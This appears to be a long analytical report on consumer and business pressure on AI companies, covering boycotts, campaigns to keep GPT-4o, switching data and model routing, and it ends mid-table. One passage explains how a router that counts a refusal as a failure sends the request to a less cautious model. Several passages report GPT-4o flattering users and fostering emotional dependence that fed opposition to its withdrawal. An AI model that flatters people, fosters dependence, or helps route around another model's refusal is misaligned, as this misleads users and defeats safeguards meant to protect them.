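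Classifiers can detect an explicit request to track protesters, but a request to sort a list of phone locations looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to Americans. The department also has reason to press for fewer refusals, since its case against Anthropic rested partly on the fear that a model would refuse a task in an emergency.

The subscribers who objected got a promise, but no outsider can check whether OpenAI and the Pentagon keep it, so it gives them no assurance of safety. OpenAI said that government rules forbid it to publish the whole contract because the system is classified, and Bullock said it was impossible to judge the limits without reading all of it. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher who defended the deal, acknowledged that AI companies will always depend somewhat on how the Pentagon interprets their terms.

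### A narrow target with easy substitutes

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman supplied most of the campaign's theory. He argued that boycotts work when they are "narrow" and "easy", meaning that they have a single target that is both symbolic and vulnerable, and take almost no effort to join. In *Quit ChatGPT* (The Guardian, 2026), he wrote that great boycotts succeeded because anyone could choose a different coffee or beer "on a Tuesday afternoon".

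ChatGPT seemed a suitable target because it was the best-known chatbot, so hurting it would get the whole industry's attention. Bregman also thought OpenAI was fragile. In a LinkedIn post reproduced in *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that the company was spending $3 for every $1 it earned and was on course to lose $14 billion that year. Switching to another chatbot would take ten seconds. QuitGPT's organisers hoped that one visible defeat would deter other companies, so that they would not need to boycott them all.

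Bregman's precedents give this theory some support. In the Guardian, he cited the 1977 boycott of Nestlé over its marketing of baby formula and the 2023 boycott of Bud Light. But the American campaign against Nestlé lasted until 1984, a long time to maintain a boycott even of something as easy to replace as instant coffee. The Bud Light boycott, which began after the brand worked with a transgender influencer, cut sales sharply within weeks, but it had no negotiated settlement to win. Examples of success also can't show how often narrow, easy boycotts fail.

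Alberto objected that the boycott was too small. The 2.5 million amounted to less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. He compared this with a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which groups of about 20 people abandoned an established convention once roughly a quarter of them pushed for a new one. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 225 million people. Alberto acknowledged that the experiment was about conventions in small groups, where people benefit from doing what others do, and not about products. The comparison also sets the bar too high, because a boycott only has to cost a company more than conceding would.

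QuitGPT was badly placed to pass even this easier test, because its demands were hard for OpenAI to meet. The donations came from the Brockmans' own money, and a company can't easily forbid its president to support a party. By May the organisers had added a second demand, that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. They would end the boycott only when their demands were "met and verified", but they did not say who would verify them. They also wanted proof that OpenAI had changed its "current trajectory", which is vague enough that they could always ask for more.

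People had also joined the boycott for different reasons. Someone who left because of advertising had no reason to return if Brockman stopped donating to Trump, so OpenAI could not expect one concession to win everyone back. Ending the donations could also have antagonised the administration, which was both a customer and a potential regulator.

Another objection is that most people who left probably went to another AI company. QuitGPT recommended smaller services that offer more privacy, such as Confer and Lumo, but it also suggested Claude and Gemini, and Claude had the visible surge. The organisers were comfortable with this, telling Psst.org, "We are not an anti-AI movement." If the aim was to punish one company, sending its customers to a competitor still serves that aim.

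People who left ChatGPT over military AI got a less consistent result. Gemini was already available to Pentagon staff through the GenAI.mil platform, and Claude was also doing military work, within Anthropic's two limits. Switching to Claude did reward a company for keeping those limits, which is a reasonable goal for a customer, but switching to Gemini is harder to explain as a protest against working with the Pentagon.

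### Whether the boycotters wanted safer AI

The campaign's leaders were mostly on the left. QuitGPT described its organisers as "democracy activists" worried about authoritarianism, and it put the slogan "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" above its demands. It expected to do well because ChatGPT's users "skew young and progressive". Supporters included the actor Mark Ruffalo, the former Democratic congressman Jamaal Bowman and the former New York mayor Bill de Blasio. The organisers also mentioned high-school students from a conservative town in Minnesota, though the students may not be conservative themselves.

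This describes the organisers better than the people who deleted the app. Sensor Tower's data do not record why people uninstall ChatGPT, and the total of 2.5 million does not separate people who disliked Trump from people who disliked advertising. Common Dreams quoted two people who announced they had cancelled after the Pentagon deal, and neither complained about how OpenAI tests its models. One, an investor, said he did not "support bootlickers", and the other, a scientist, objected to funding companies that support "wars of aggression".

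Safety was part of the campaign in a broad sense. It opposed mass surveillance and weapons that kill without human control, which are among the worst uses a government could make of AI, and the site's complaint about delusions concerned harm to ChatGPT's users. But the conditions QuitGPT set in February and May for ending the boycott did not include testing models for dangerous abilities, publishing the results or releasing new models more slowly. OpenAI could have met every condition without making its next model safer.

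That may partly explain why the campaign grew so quickly. A donation to Trump and the phrase "killer robots" need no explanation. A demand for better testing before release would have been harder to fit into an Instagram post, and few users could have judged whether OpenAI had met it.

### Marcus's call to boycott the whole industry

In May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, named QuitGPT as one sign of a wider backlash in *The growing AI backlash*. On 9 September, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he called for a boycott of the whole industry on safety grounds. He argued that the labs were, by their own admission, doing something dangerous without the public's consent, and that neither they nor the government had a serious plan. His evidence included a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who put the chance that AI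 kills everyone within ten years above 10%.

Marcus worries about catastrophes such as engineered pathogens, wars started or escalated by AI-made disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure, though he does not expect extinction. He thinks the danger comes from unreliable systems with too much access to the world, rather than from machines that are too clever. He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people cannot trust to follow instructions, and to keep such systems off the internet. He wrote that "we can lift the ban" if the frontier labs "get their house in order."

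Marcus's boycott solves the problem of customers moving from one lab to another, because no lab gains if people leave all of them. In most other respects it is the opposite of what Bregman recommends, since it targets an entire industry and requires people to give up a useful tool instead of replacing it. It also invites free riding, because people who keep using AI benefit just as much if the boycott succeeds.

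Meeting Marcus's condition would also cost a lab far more than amending a contract. He thinks companies must either make language models reliable, which he says they do not know how to do, or return to deterministic methods, which always give the same output for the same input. A lab that agreed would give up the product that brings in most of its money. Marcus seems to recognise how unlikely that is. He would prefer government action and calls the boycott "a last but possibly necessary resort". He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the United States should make a deal with China.

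In 2026, nearly 150 French public figures, including the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux, also called on everyone who is not obliged to use generative AI to boycott it, according to Clubic's *Près de 150 personnalités appellent au boycott de l'IA générative* (2026). Their main concerns were young people's thinking skills and emotional dependence. Exempting people whose employers require them to use AI is fair, but it leaves much of the industry's income untouched, because most of that income comes from businesses.

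Any response to Marcus's appeal was too small to show up in the companies' totals. Anthropic was still growing quickly in October, the month after he published the appeal. OpenAI was not, but a boycott of all generative AI should have hurt both companies.

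## Users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o and AI companions

In August 2025, about six months before QuitGPT, other ChatGPT users pressed OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, which it had just replaced with GPT-5, and won a concession within about a day. Some relied on GPT-4o for work and others thought of it as a friend, while critics complained that it flattered people and encouraged them to depend on it. A year later, users of AI companions in China protested when several companies withdrew the companions as new national rules came in. In both cases, customers wanted to keep products that other people considered unsafe.

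### Getting GPT-4o back

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to the model because its answers had become too flattering, as many users had complained. On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that users got no notice, because the older models vanished as soon as an account received GPT-5.

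An angry Reddit post saying that GPT-4o had helped its writer through anxiety and depression got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that complaints soon filled a question session Altman was holding on Reddit about the GPT-5 launch. On 8 August he replied, "ok, we hear you all on 4o", and promised to restore the model for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, but free users could not.

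Altman admitted that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much people valued parts of GPT-4o, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He also wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology, and that this made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. He planned to make GPT-5 "warmer", though less polarising than GPT-4o. He promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal, but said OpenAI would decide how long to keep the model based on usage.

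### How many people took part

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many subscribers cancelled in August, and the number of people who campaigned publicly was small. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, found 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August, from only 381 accounts. Wu's collection, which covers 38 languages and runs to the end of March 2026, contains 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, or about ten each. By February a petition had more than 20,000 signatures, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which relayed a report in Wired. Many people who missed the model probably never used the hashtag, but these numbers are far below the 2.5 million that QuitGPT claimed.

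Many more people were still using GPT-4o. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. If that is a share of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users, it comes to about 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of its 50 million subscribers, since only paying customers could choose the model. At $20 a month each, they would have paid about $216 million a year. These estimates would be lower if OpenAI meant a share of daily users.

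### The retirement in 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as "creative ideation" and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The company had since tried to build what these subscribers liked into newer versions, and wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*.

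This protest was louder than the first. Posting in Wu's collection peaked around the retirement, and users again threatened to cancel. Fans in China, who need a VPN to reach ChatGPT, wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, two of OpenAI's investors. OpenAI retired the model anyway. In August everyone had lost it at once, but by February most people were used to its successors. Altman had set usage as the test, and OpenAI had itself helped to lower usage by making GPT-5 the default and keeping GPT-4o from free users.

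Keeping the model had also become riskier. By November 2025 families had sued OpenAI over suicides they linked to ChatGPT conversations. That month a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as "roon", called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, according to Wu. OpenAI did not give either as a reason in the announcements that Mint and eWeek reported, so it is uncertain whether they influenced the decision.

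Subscribers got only 15 days' notice. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, which lets them build the models into their own software, are entitled to much more. The table draws on OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, *Model release notes* and *Deprecations*.

| Customers | What OpenAI withdrew | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| All ChatGPT users | GPT-4o, August 2025 | None |
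| ChatGPT subscribers | GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| Business and education customers | GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT, April 2026 | About nine weeks from the January announcement |
| ChatGPT subscribers | GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days |
| ChatGPT subscribers | o3, August 2026 | 90 days |
| API developers | Any generally available model | At least six months, unless safety or compliance requires less |

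The campaign may have contributed to the longer notice for GPT-4.5 and o3, but that is a guess. It was still going in October 2026, when a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The supporter complained that OpenAI considered the model too outdated to keep but too valuable to give away. GPT-4o is due to leave the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

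### Why the first protest worked

In August the protesters wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI could restore it almost at once. The model already existed, so the main cost was the computing power to run it. OpenAI did weigh that cost, since it kept the more expensive GPT-4.5 for its Pro plan, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

Restoring GPT-4o was also likely to win back customers who had cancelled over its removal, whereas no single concession could have won back QuitGPT's supporters. OpenAI was hearing from people who were still paying and could say exactly what they missed. It could also withdraw the model again later, as it did.

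Each protester wanted back a model they had used themselves, so free riding was less of a problem. Lai found that about 27% of the posts expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o and about 13% described relying on it for work.

Their attachment also kept them with OpenAI. Hirschman argued that loyalty makes customers more likely to stay and complain. No rival sold GPT-4o, and only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. Loyalty made the protesters persistent, but it may have made their threats to cancel less credible in February.

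### Companion users in China

AI companions are chatbots that play a lasting character, such as a friend, a partner or a dead relative. On 10 April 2026, five Chinese state agencies issued rules for services that offer this kind of sustained emotional interaction, effective 15 July. The rules forbid companies from encouraging harmful emotional dependence and ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, but not for adults.

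Three large companies withdrew the feature that let people create their own characters. Tencent removed it from Yuanbao on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen had done the same by 15 July. Several specialised companion apps, including ByteDance's Maoxiang, stayed open with new restrictions.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network. They searched for posts published between 10 April and 10 August, used a language model to pick out the relevant ones, and drew a random sample of 120 that varied in date, length and number of comments. By the time they collected the discussions, 31 of those posts were inaccessible. They read and coded the remaining 89, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. The sample shows what some users did and argued, but it can't show how common any view was.

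Some users cancelled subscriptions, uninstalled apps or said they would buy nothing more from the company. Others called for boycotts, tried to get hashtags trending and urged people to leave low ratings in app stores en masse. They shared complaint templates and lists of authorities to contact, including consumer-protection and telecommunications agencies. Some appealed to the press and the courts. They argued that companies had cut a core service without consent or disposed of users' digital property.

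Users disagreed about whom to target. Some Doubao users wanted to give Maoxiang low ratings to put pressure on ByteDance, and some called people who moved to Maoxiang traitors. Maoxiang users objected that this would hurt people whose own companions had nothing to do with Doubao's decision. Others opposed reporting a service to the authorities because closer scrutiny might end everyone's access.

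There is no sign that the protesters won anything comparable to OpenAI's reversal. Yuan and colleagues warn that users' posts can't establish whether the tactics worked, and their record of the platforms' measures lists no company that had reversed a withdrawal by 10 August. Doubao let people view and save their old conversations until 15 October, but it announced this together with the closure, so it was probably not a concession.

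The Chinese companies may have been less free to concede than OpenAI, because restoring the characters could have brought trouble with regulators. Users pointed out that other companion apps had stayed open, and some suspected companies of closing free characters to push people towards paid products. Other users replied that the surviving apps had different functions and safeguards. The study's evidence isn't enough to determine the companies' motives.

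### Pressure against safeguards

Removing GPT-4o was only partly a safety measure. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a better model and listed less "emotional reliance" among its improvements. Moving sensitive or emotional conversations to another model was more clearly a safeguard. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might do this regardless of which model the user had chosen. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, about a fifth objected to this or to other changes in the model's behaviour. That share is approximate because Wu classified the posts with a language model and has not finished checking the results.

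*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If that is right, the products that make people most dependent will also have the most determined defenders. The paper suggests that the protest was grief rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That may be true of many protesters, but not of those who had built their work around GPT-4o.

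Customers can also push a company towards safer behaviour, as they did when they complained about the flattering update in April 2025. But a company that responds to its customers will tighten or loosen a safeguard according to what they want, and the Pentagon had also wanted fewer limits. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was working to reduce "unnecessary refusals", make answers less "preachy" and develop a version of ChatGPT for adults, according to eWeek. These changes suit customers who disliked ChatGPT's caution, though they need not make it more dangerous, since some refusals are unnecessary.

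Many of the Keep4o demands were compatible with safety. The most common, in 46% of the posts that made a demand, was for OpenAI to be more accountable, for example by disclosing and explaining major changes to its models. Safety researchers want that as well. Publishing GPT-4o's weights would be riskier, and a much bigger concession than the one OpenAI made in August 2025, because OpenAI could never recall the model or add safeguards to the copies.

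### The users' case that removal did harm

Users argued that taking away a model they relied on was harmful. A creative professional quoted by Lai called losing GPT-4o without warning "a huge blow to business". After the final shutdown, another user wrote, "I owe my renewed will to live to GPT-4o", according to Mint. Chinese users argued that people often turn to AI because they have no other emotional support, so removing it can leave them with none. If so, a sudden withdrawal could hurt the vulnerable people that safeguards are meant to protect.

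They also objected to losing a choice they thought was theirs. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one person wrote. Lai found that complaints about lost choice tended to appear alongside the language of rights. She concluded that the forced change helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, though an association in nine days of posts can't prove that.

These accounts can't settle whether those users would have been better off keeping the model, because they come from people who chose to post, and someone who depends on a chatbot may sincerely believe it helps. But the argument for a gentler withdrawal doesn't depend on the answer. Wu points out that large organisations can protect themselves through contracts, while individuals usually can't, and OpenAI's notice periods fit that pattern.

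The Chinese users proposed ways to reduce the harm, such as age-based protections, time reminders, complete exports of their conversations, read-only access and longer notice. Some would have accepted identity checks or reasonable charges if they could keep their companions. If a product is too dangerous to leave running, a company could still offer exports and read-only access.

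## How easily customers switch between AI services

The users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted something that no rival sold, but most AI customers have alternatives, because several labs sell similar services at similar prices. Payment records now show how often people use those alternatives. These records matter for every kind of customer pressure, because a threat to leave works only if the customer could really leave.

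### What card records show about consumers

In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used anonymised records from the payments company Fiserv to study who pays for AI and how long they keep paying. The records cover 174 million US consumers and 114 billion card transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. For the main results, the economists counted a person only in months with at least 20 transactions, so that the card was probably the person's main one. That left 82 million people, according to Market Business News' *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

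In April 2026, 2.9% of these consumers paid at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI was paid by 2.4% and Anthropic by 0.5%. Nearly all of those who paid were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people earning less than $50,000. The records leave out free users and business accounts. Other estimates range from about 2% of US households to 4.5% of consumers, the figure PYMNTS gave in October.

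Depending on the provider, 20% to 45% of paying customers were still paying the same provider a year later, a lower share than for many other subscription products. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because customers who switch to paying through an app store could be counted as having left, and some who leave come back. A provider that keeps 45% of its subscribers has to replace more than half of them every year to stay the same size.

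Some people pay for two services at once, which economists call multihoming. Kirby Plessas, whom Michigan Public (2026) interviewed, spends a total of $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini. Egan and colleagues found that multihoming was common but had declined as providers added abilities their rivals already had. In April, at most about one in six paying consumers could have subscribed to both ChatGPT and Claude, because so few paid Anthropic.

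To explain these patterns, the economists built a statistical model of demand. A person might pay for both ChatGPT and Claude out of enthusiasm for AI in general, or because having one makes the other more useful. The records follow the same people for many months, so the model can separate the two explanations. It can also estimate how strongly people prefer one provider.

Consumers differ a great deal in how much they value AI, but much less in which company they want it from. Somebody who values ChatGPT tends to value Claude too. Consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes, so a second subscription adds less value than it once did. They are also very sensitive to price. Economists measure this by price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of -4, for example, a lab that raised its price by 5% would lose about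 20% of its sales.

Two of the economists, Vincent Yao and Mark Egan, sit unpaid on Fiserv's advisory council, and Yao is also a paid consultant to the company. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the study's design, analysis or publication. Fiserv has no obvious stake in whether AI customers are loyal, so the paper's lack of peer review is probably the bigger concern.

### Where new subscribers come from

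Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases. A British working paper, *Who Pays for AI?*, has similar evidence from 14.2 million bank and card accounts. Infobae's *El gasto anual de los británicos en inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that sign-ups to Claude rose by 39.5% around Anthropic's major releases, compared with 10% in a randomly chosen period.

Claude's share of British consumers' direct payments to AI companies rose from 7.4% in December 2025 to 29.4% in July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 73.5% to 52.5%. Most of Claude's new subscribers had not switched from ChatGPT. About a fifth had paid for ChatGPT and cancelled, and the rest either still paid for it or had not been paying for it before. More expensive plans also explain about a quarter of Claude's gain, since 6.2% of its subscribers paid more than £80 a month, compared with 0.3% of ChatGPT's.

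Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues (2026) go further in *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, arguing that the labs are hardly taking customers from one another. Every major launch they tracked coincided with growth in the whole market, and Claude's user base grew when OpenAI released a model. This is hard to reconcile with switching that peaks at launches, but both could be true, because in a growing market a lab can lose subscribers to a rival and still gain subscribers overall that month. Users can also add a free app without dropping another, whereas they think harder about paying for two.

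The newer subscribers are also less well-off. In Britain, early subscribers earned 70% more than the average worker, but recent ones earn only 30% more, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. If people with less money watch prices more closely, consumers may become even quicker to switch.

### Why banks call AI subscriptions sticky

PNC Bank's economists studied payments by the bank's own customers and reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They described AI subscriptions as "getting stickier", lasting seven months on average, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*.

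The two sets of figures are compatible. If subscribers left at a steady rate and stayed seven months on average, about a seventh would leave each month and only 16% would remain after a year, which is below Egan and colleagues' range. But PNC's average may include subscriptions that are still running, in which case people will end up staying longer than seven months. "Stickier" also describes a change over time, so subscriptions can last longer than they did last year and still be short.

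Some subscribers who stay probably do so through inattention. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) examined ten subscription services, though its evidence is not about AI. It looked at what happened when a customer's payment card was replaced, since the old card stops working and the customer has to decide whether to renew. *The high price of our increasingly subscription-based lifestyle* (Harford, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the study, reported that cancellations rose from 2% in a typical month to at least 8% when a card was replaced. The study estimated that this inertia, which could come from inattention or the bother of cancelling, roughly doubles what sellers earn from a given group of subscribers.

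AI subscribers leave quickly even by this standard. Among people whose cards were replaced a year after they signed up for one of the ten services, around 35% were still subscribed after two years, according to NBER's *Consumer Inattention and Subscription Renewals*. Some AI providers keep a smaller share after one year. The comparison is loose because AI services are new and many people are still trying them out.

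A call to boycott an AI service draws subscribers' attention to a payment they had stopped noticing, much as replacing a payment card does, so some of those who cancel were no longer using the service. The lab loses their money but can't win them back by conceding. Inertia may also keep people who switch to a rival in protest from switching back, long after they have forgotten why they left.

### Whether the boycott of early 2026 left a trace

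The Fiserv records run to the end of April 2026, so they include the weeks after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, when QuitGPT was urging people to cancel. But card records show only that someone paid or stopped paying, not why. The switching that Egan and colleagues identified followed model releases.

Ordinary turnover is so large that the boycott's effect would be hard to see. If customers leave at a steady rate, a lab that keeps 45% of them over a year loses about 6% a month. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in early March, so roughly 3 million would have cancelled in a normal month, or 100,000 a day. QuitGPT's organisers estimated 200,000 cancellations, which equals two days of normal departures and would have raised March cancellations by about 7%. Even if all 2.5 million people the campaign claimed had cancelled paid plans, that would have been less than a month of normal departures.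 The estimate of normal departures applies an American rate to customers worldwide and ignores that new subscribers usually leave faster than old ones, but it would have to be several times too high to change the conclusion.

A rough upper estimate also suggests that few paying customers have left ChatGPT for Claude. In April, 0.5% of US consumers paid Anthropic. If about a fifth of them had cancelled ChatGPT, as in Britain, those switchers would be 0.1% of consumers, or about one for every 24 people still paying OpenAI. This counts everyone who ever switched, for any reason.

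Claude was already growing before the boycott. Consumer spending on it began rising sharply around the end of 2025, according to card data in The New Consumer (2026), and the British economists date the change to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and the spread of Claude Code. Claude had record numbers of paying subscribers by late March, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Surge in Subscriptions*, and about 75% more in June than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The Pentagon dispute may have added to this growth, but the card data can't separate its effect from the product's popularity.

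Sensor Tower treated the surge in uninstalls as a sign of change. Its 2026 report found that users were increasingly willing to switch, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026). But ChatGPT passed a billion monthly app users at about the same time.

### Businesses that pay several suppliers

Businesses rarely have to choose a single AI service. Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards, tracks payments by more than 70,000 firms. In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, up from 16.6% a year earlier, while the share paying OpenAI was unchanged at 40.6%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Only about 56% of the firms paid for any AI in September, and the two October shares add up to 85%, so at least half of the firms that buy AI must have been paying both labs. Most of Anthropic's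 new customers seem to have added Claude without dropping ChatGPT.

The pattern is milder among small British firms. Capital on Tap, which issues cards to small businesses, found that more than one in four AI buyers used several providers. Its chief executive, Damian Brychcy, said the balance between them "can flip inside a single quarter", according to TechRadar's *UK small businesses are spending big on Anthropic*. Some of these firms may have forgotten to cancel a trial. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025), a survey of business leaders, found that the vast majority of organisations that used generative AI used several models at once. Harvard's D3 Institute suggested that some do so to avoid depending on one supplier.

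Claude's standing against ChatGPT varies enormously with which customers are counted and whether the measure is people or money.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of AI assistants, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 10.3% | The Nation (Thailand) |
| US consumers who paid, April 2026 | 2.4% | 0.5% | Egan and colleagues |
| Active UK subscribers to AI assistants, July 2026 | 71.2% | 27.1% | Infobae |
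| UK consumers' direct spending, July 2026 | 52.5% | 29.4% | Infobae |
| UK small firms' AI spending, second quarter of 2026 | 27.3% | 54.1% | Capital on Tap |
| US firms on Ramp that paid, October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | Freedom Bunker |

Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, calculated that 1% of companies account for 80% of business spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026). Among Ramp's customers, 1% would be about 700 firms. Kharazian thinks that buyers have the leverage when negotiating large contracts, and that the labs respond with discounts. If so, the customers best placed to ask for safety assurances have mostly been asking for lower prices.

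Businesses also respond to price across the whole market, though less strongly. In August and September, the firms on Ramp spent almost the same amount on tokens (the fragments of text by which labs meter usage) as prices fell and their usage rose. Steady spending implies an elasticity of about -1, as when a 20% price cut leads to a 25% rise in usage. Some of the extra usage would have come without the price cut, so the true response may be weaker. This estimate covers all suppliers together. A lab that raised its price alone should expect to lose much more business, because its customers could buy the same kind of service elsewhere and many already have an account there.

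### How a router chooses a model

A firm with several suppliers can let software divide the work between them. In multi-vendor routing, a program called a router stands between the firm's systems and the labs and sends each request to whichever model suits it best. It typically works like this:

1. The firm connects its software to the router instead of directly to a lab.
2. It sets rules, such as which companies may receive customer data, the highest price it will pay and the longest it will wait for an answer.
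3. When a request arrives, the router discards any model that breaks a rule. It then estimates how hard the task is, either from simple clues like its type and length or by having a small model classify it.
4. The router sends the request to the cheapest remaining model that should do the task well enough.
5. If that model is overloaded, or its answer fails an automatic check, the router tries another.
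6. It records the cost and the result, and the firm uses these records to adjust the rules.

The savings can be large because prices differ so much. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that Anthropic's Fable model cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4 in June, and that some firms cut their spending by up to 95% by keeping the expensive models for complex tasks. At that price ratio, a firm would have to send about 97% of its tokens to the cheap model to save 95%, while sending 80% would save 78%.

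Many tasks evidently don't need the best model. On OpenRouter, a widely used routing service, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud, customers don't concentrate their usage on the most capable models, and much weaker ones dominate work such as translation.

Routing lets a buyer move gradually. A firm unhappy with a lab's safety record could cut that lab's share of its requests from 60% to 40% in an afternoon, then restore it if the lab responded. It could also add a safety condition to its routing rules, such as allowing only models whose developers publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities. As with leaving entirely, the firm would have to tell the lab why.

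A router can also undermine a lab's safeguards. If the firm's automatic check counts a refusal as a failed answer, the router passes the request to the next model, which may be less cautious. If that model answers, the firm gets what the first lab refused to provide, and the first lab loses the sale.

Much business use probably does not pass through a router. Ramp's economists found that firms' token usage drops at weekends about as sharply as their ordinary card spending. Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly usage in the third quarter, down from 9.8% in late 2025. The economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most of the work. Switching takes more than a change of settings for an employee who keeps a favourite chatbot open all day.

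### What still ties customers to a supplier

A consumer who changes chatbots may leave behind saved conversations, uploaded files and anything the old service's memory feature has stored about them. For a heavy user, the work of moving these could easily outweigh saving a few dollars a month. Habit also matters, though many people seem to try more than one service. In a survey of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI service, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Microsoft's Copilot, according to PYMNTS's *Data Shows Consumers Are Locking in Their AI Habits Early* (2026). That is an average of at least 1.6 services each, although PYMNTS concluded that most people start with one service and stop there.

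Phones have a clearer effect on which assistant people use. Respondents who used an assistant built into their phone were about equally likely to have used ChatGPT, Gemini or Google Assistant, probably because people tend to use their phone's default. Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, so many Assistant users will switch without choosing to.

Switching is harder for businesses. A new supplier usually has to pass a security review before it can receive company data, and staff have to learn the new tools. The instructions a firm has written for one model may also work less well on another. This matters most for agents, which carry out many steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time on one model completes a 30-step task without error in 74% of attempts. If the same instructions give 97% accuracy per step on a rival's model, that falls to 40%. The firm then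 has to rewrite and retest the instructions before it can switch.

Even the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, and few customers would accept that much disruption over a supplier's conduct. A firm that has committed to a minimum payment has even less reason to leave early.

Bundling AI with office software makes it harder for customers to leave some AI companies and easier to leave others. Google began including Gemini in Workspace, its office software, by default while slightly raising the price of the package. Microsoft gives business users some Copilot features free but charges $30 a month for the version that works inside Office. The Information pointed out that such offers could lead firms to cancel ChatGPT or Claude. They also make it harder for customers to put pressure on Google and Microsoft, because a firm can't stop paying for Gemini without also giving up Google's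 email and document software.

Customers could also stop using AI altogether instead of switching services. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford, used experiments to measure how much money US adults would want in return for going without chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50, but the median was only $11.40, so a few people who depend heavily on AI raised the average. Most people would therefore give up little by joining a boycott of the whole industry, such as the one Marcus proposed. Those who would give up the most are probably among the labs' best customers.

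### Why easy switching also weakens pressure for safety

Easy switching makes a customer's threat to leave believable, but it also makes that customer easier to replace. More than half of subscribers leave each year, so a lab that loses one over its safety record can recruit from the many who are leaving rivals over price.

Easy switching also makes a lab that spends more on safety easier to undercut. Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, and OpenAI was considering large cuts too, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Egan and colleagues expect such competition to leave most of the benefit of AI with consumers. That saves people money, but it leaves labs less profit to pay for precautions that customers haven't asked for.

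Suppose a lab has 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $12 a month to serve. Its margin is $80 million a month. The lab then adds a second model that screens every conversation for help with weapons or hacking, which costs $1 per subscriber per month. It can absorb that cost or raise its price by 5% to $21. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What happens | Price | Elasticity | Subscribers | Margin on each | Total monthly margin |
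|---|---|---|---|---|---|
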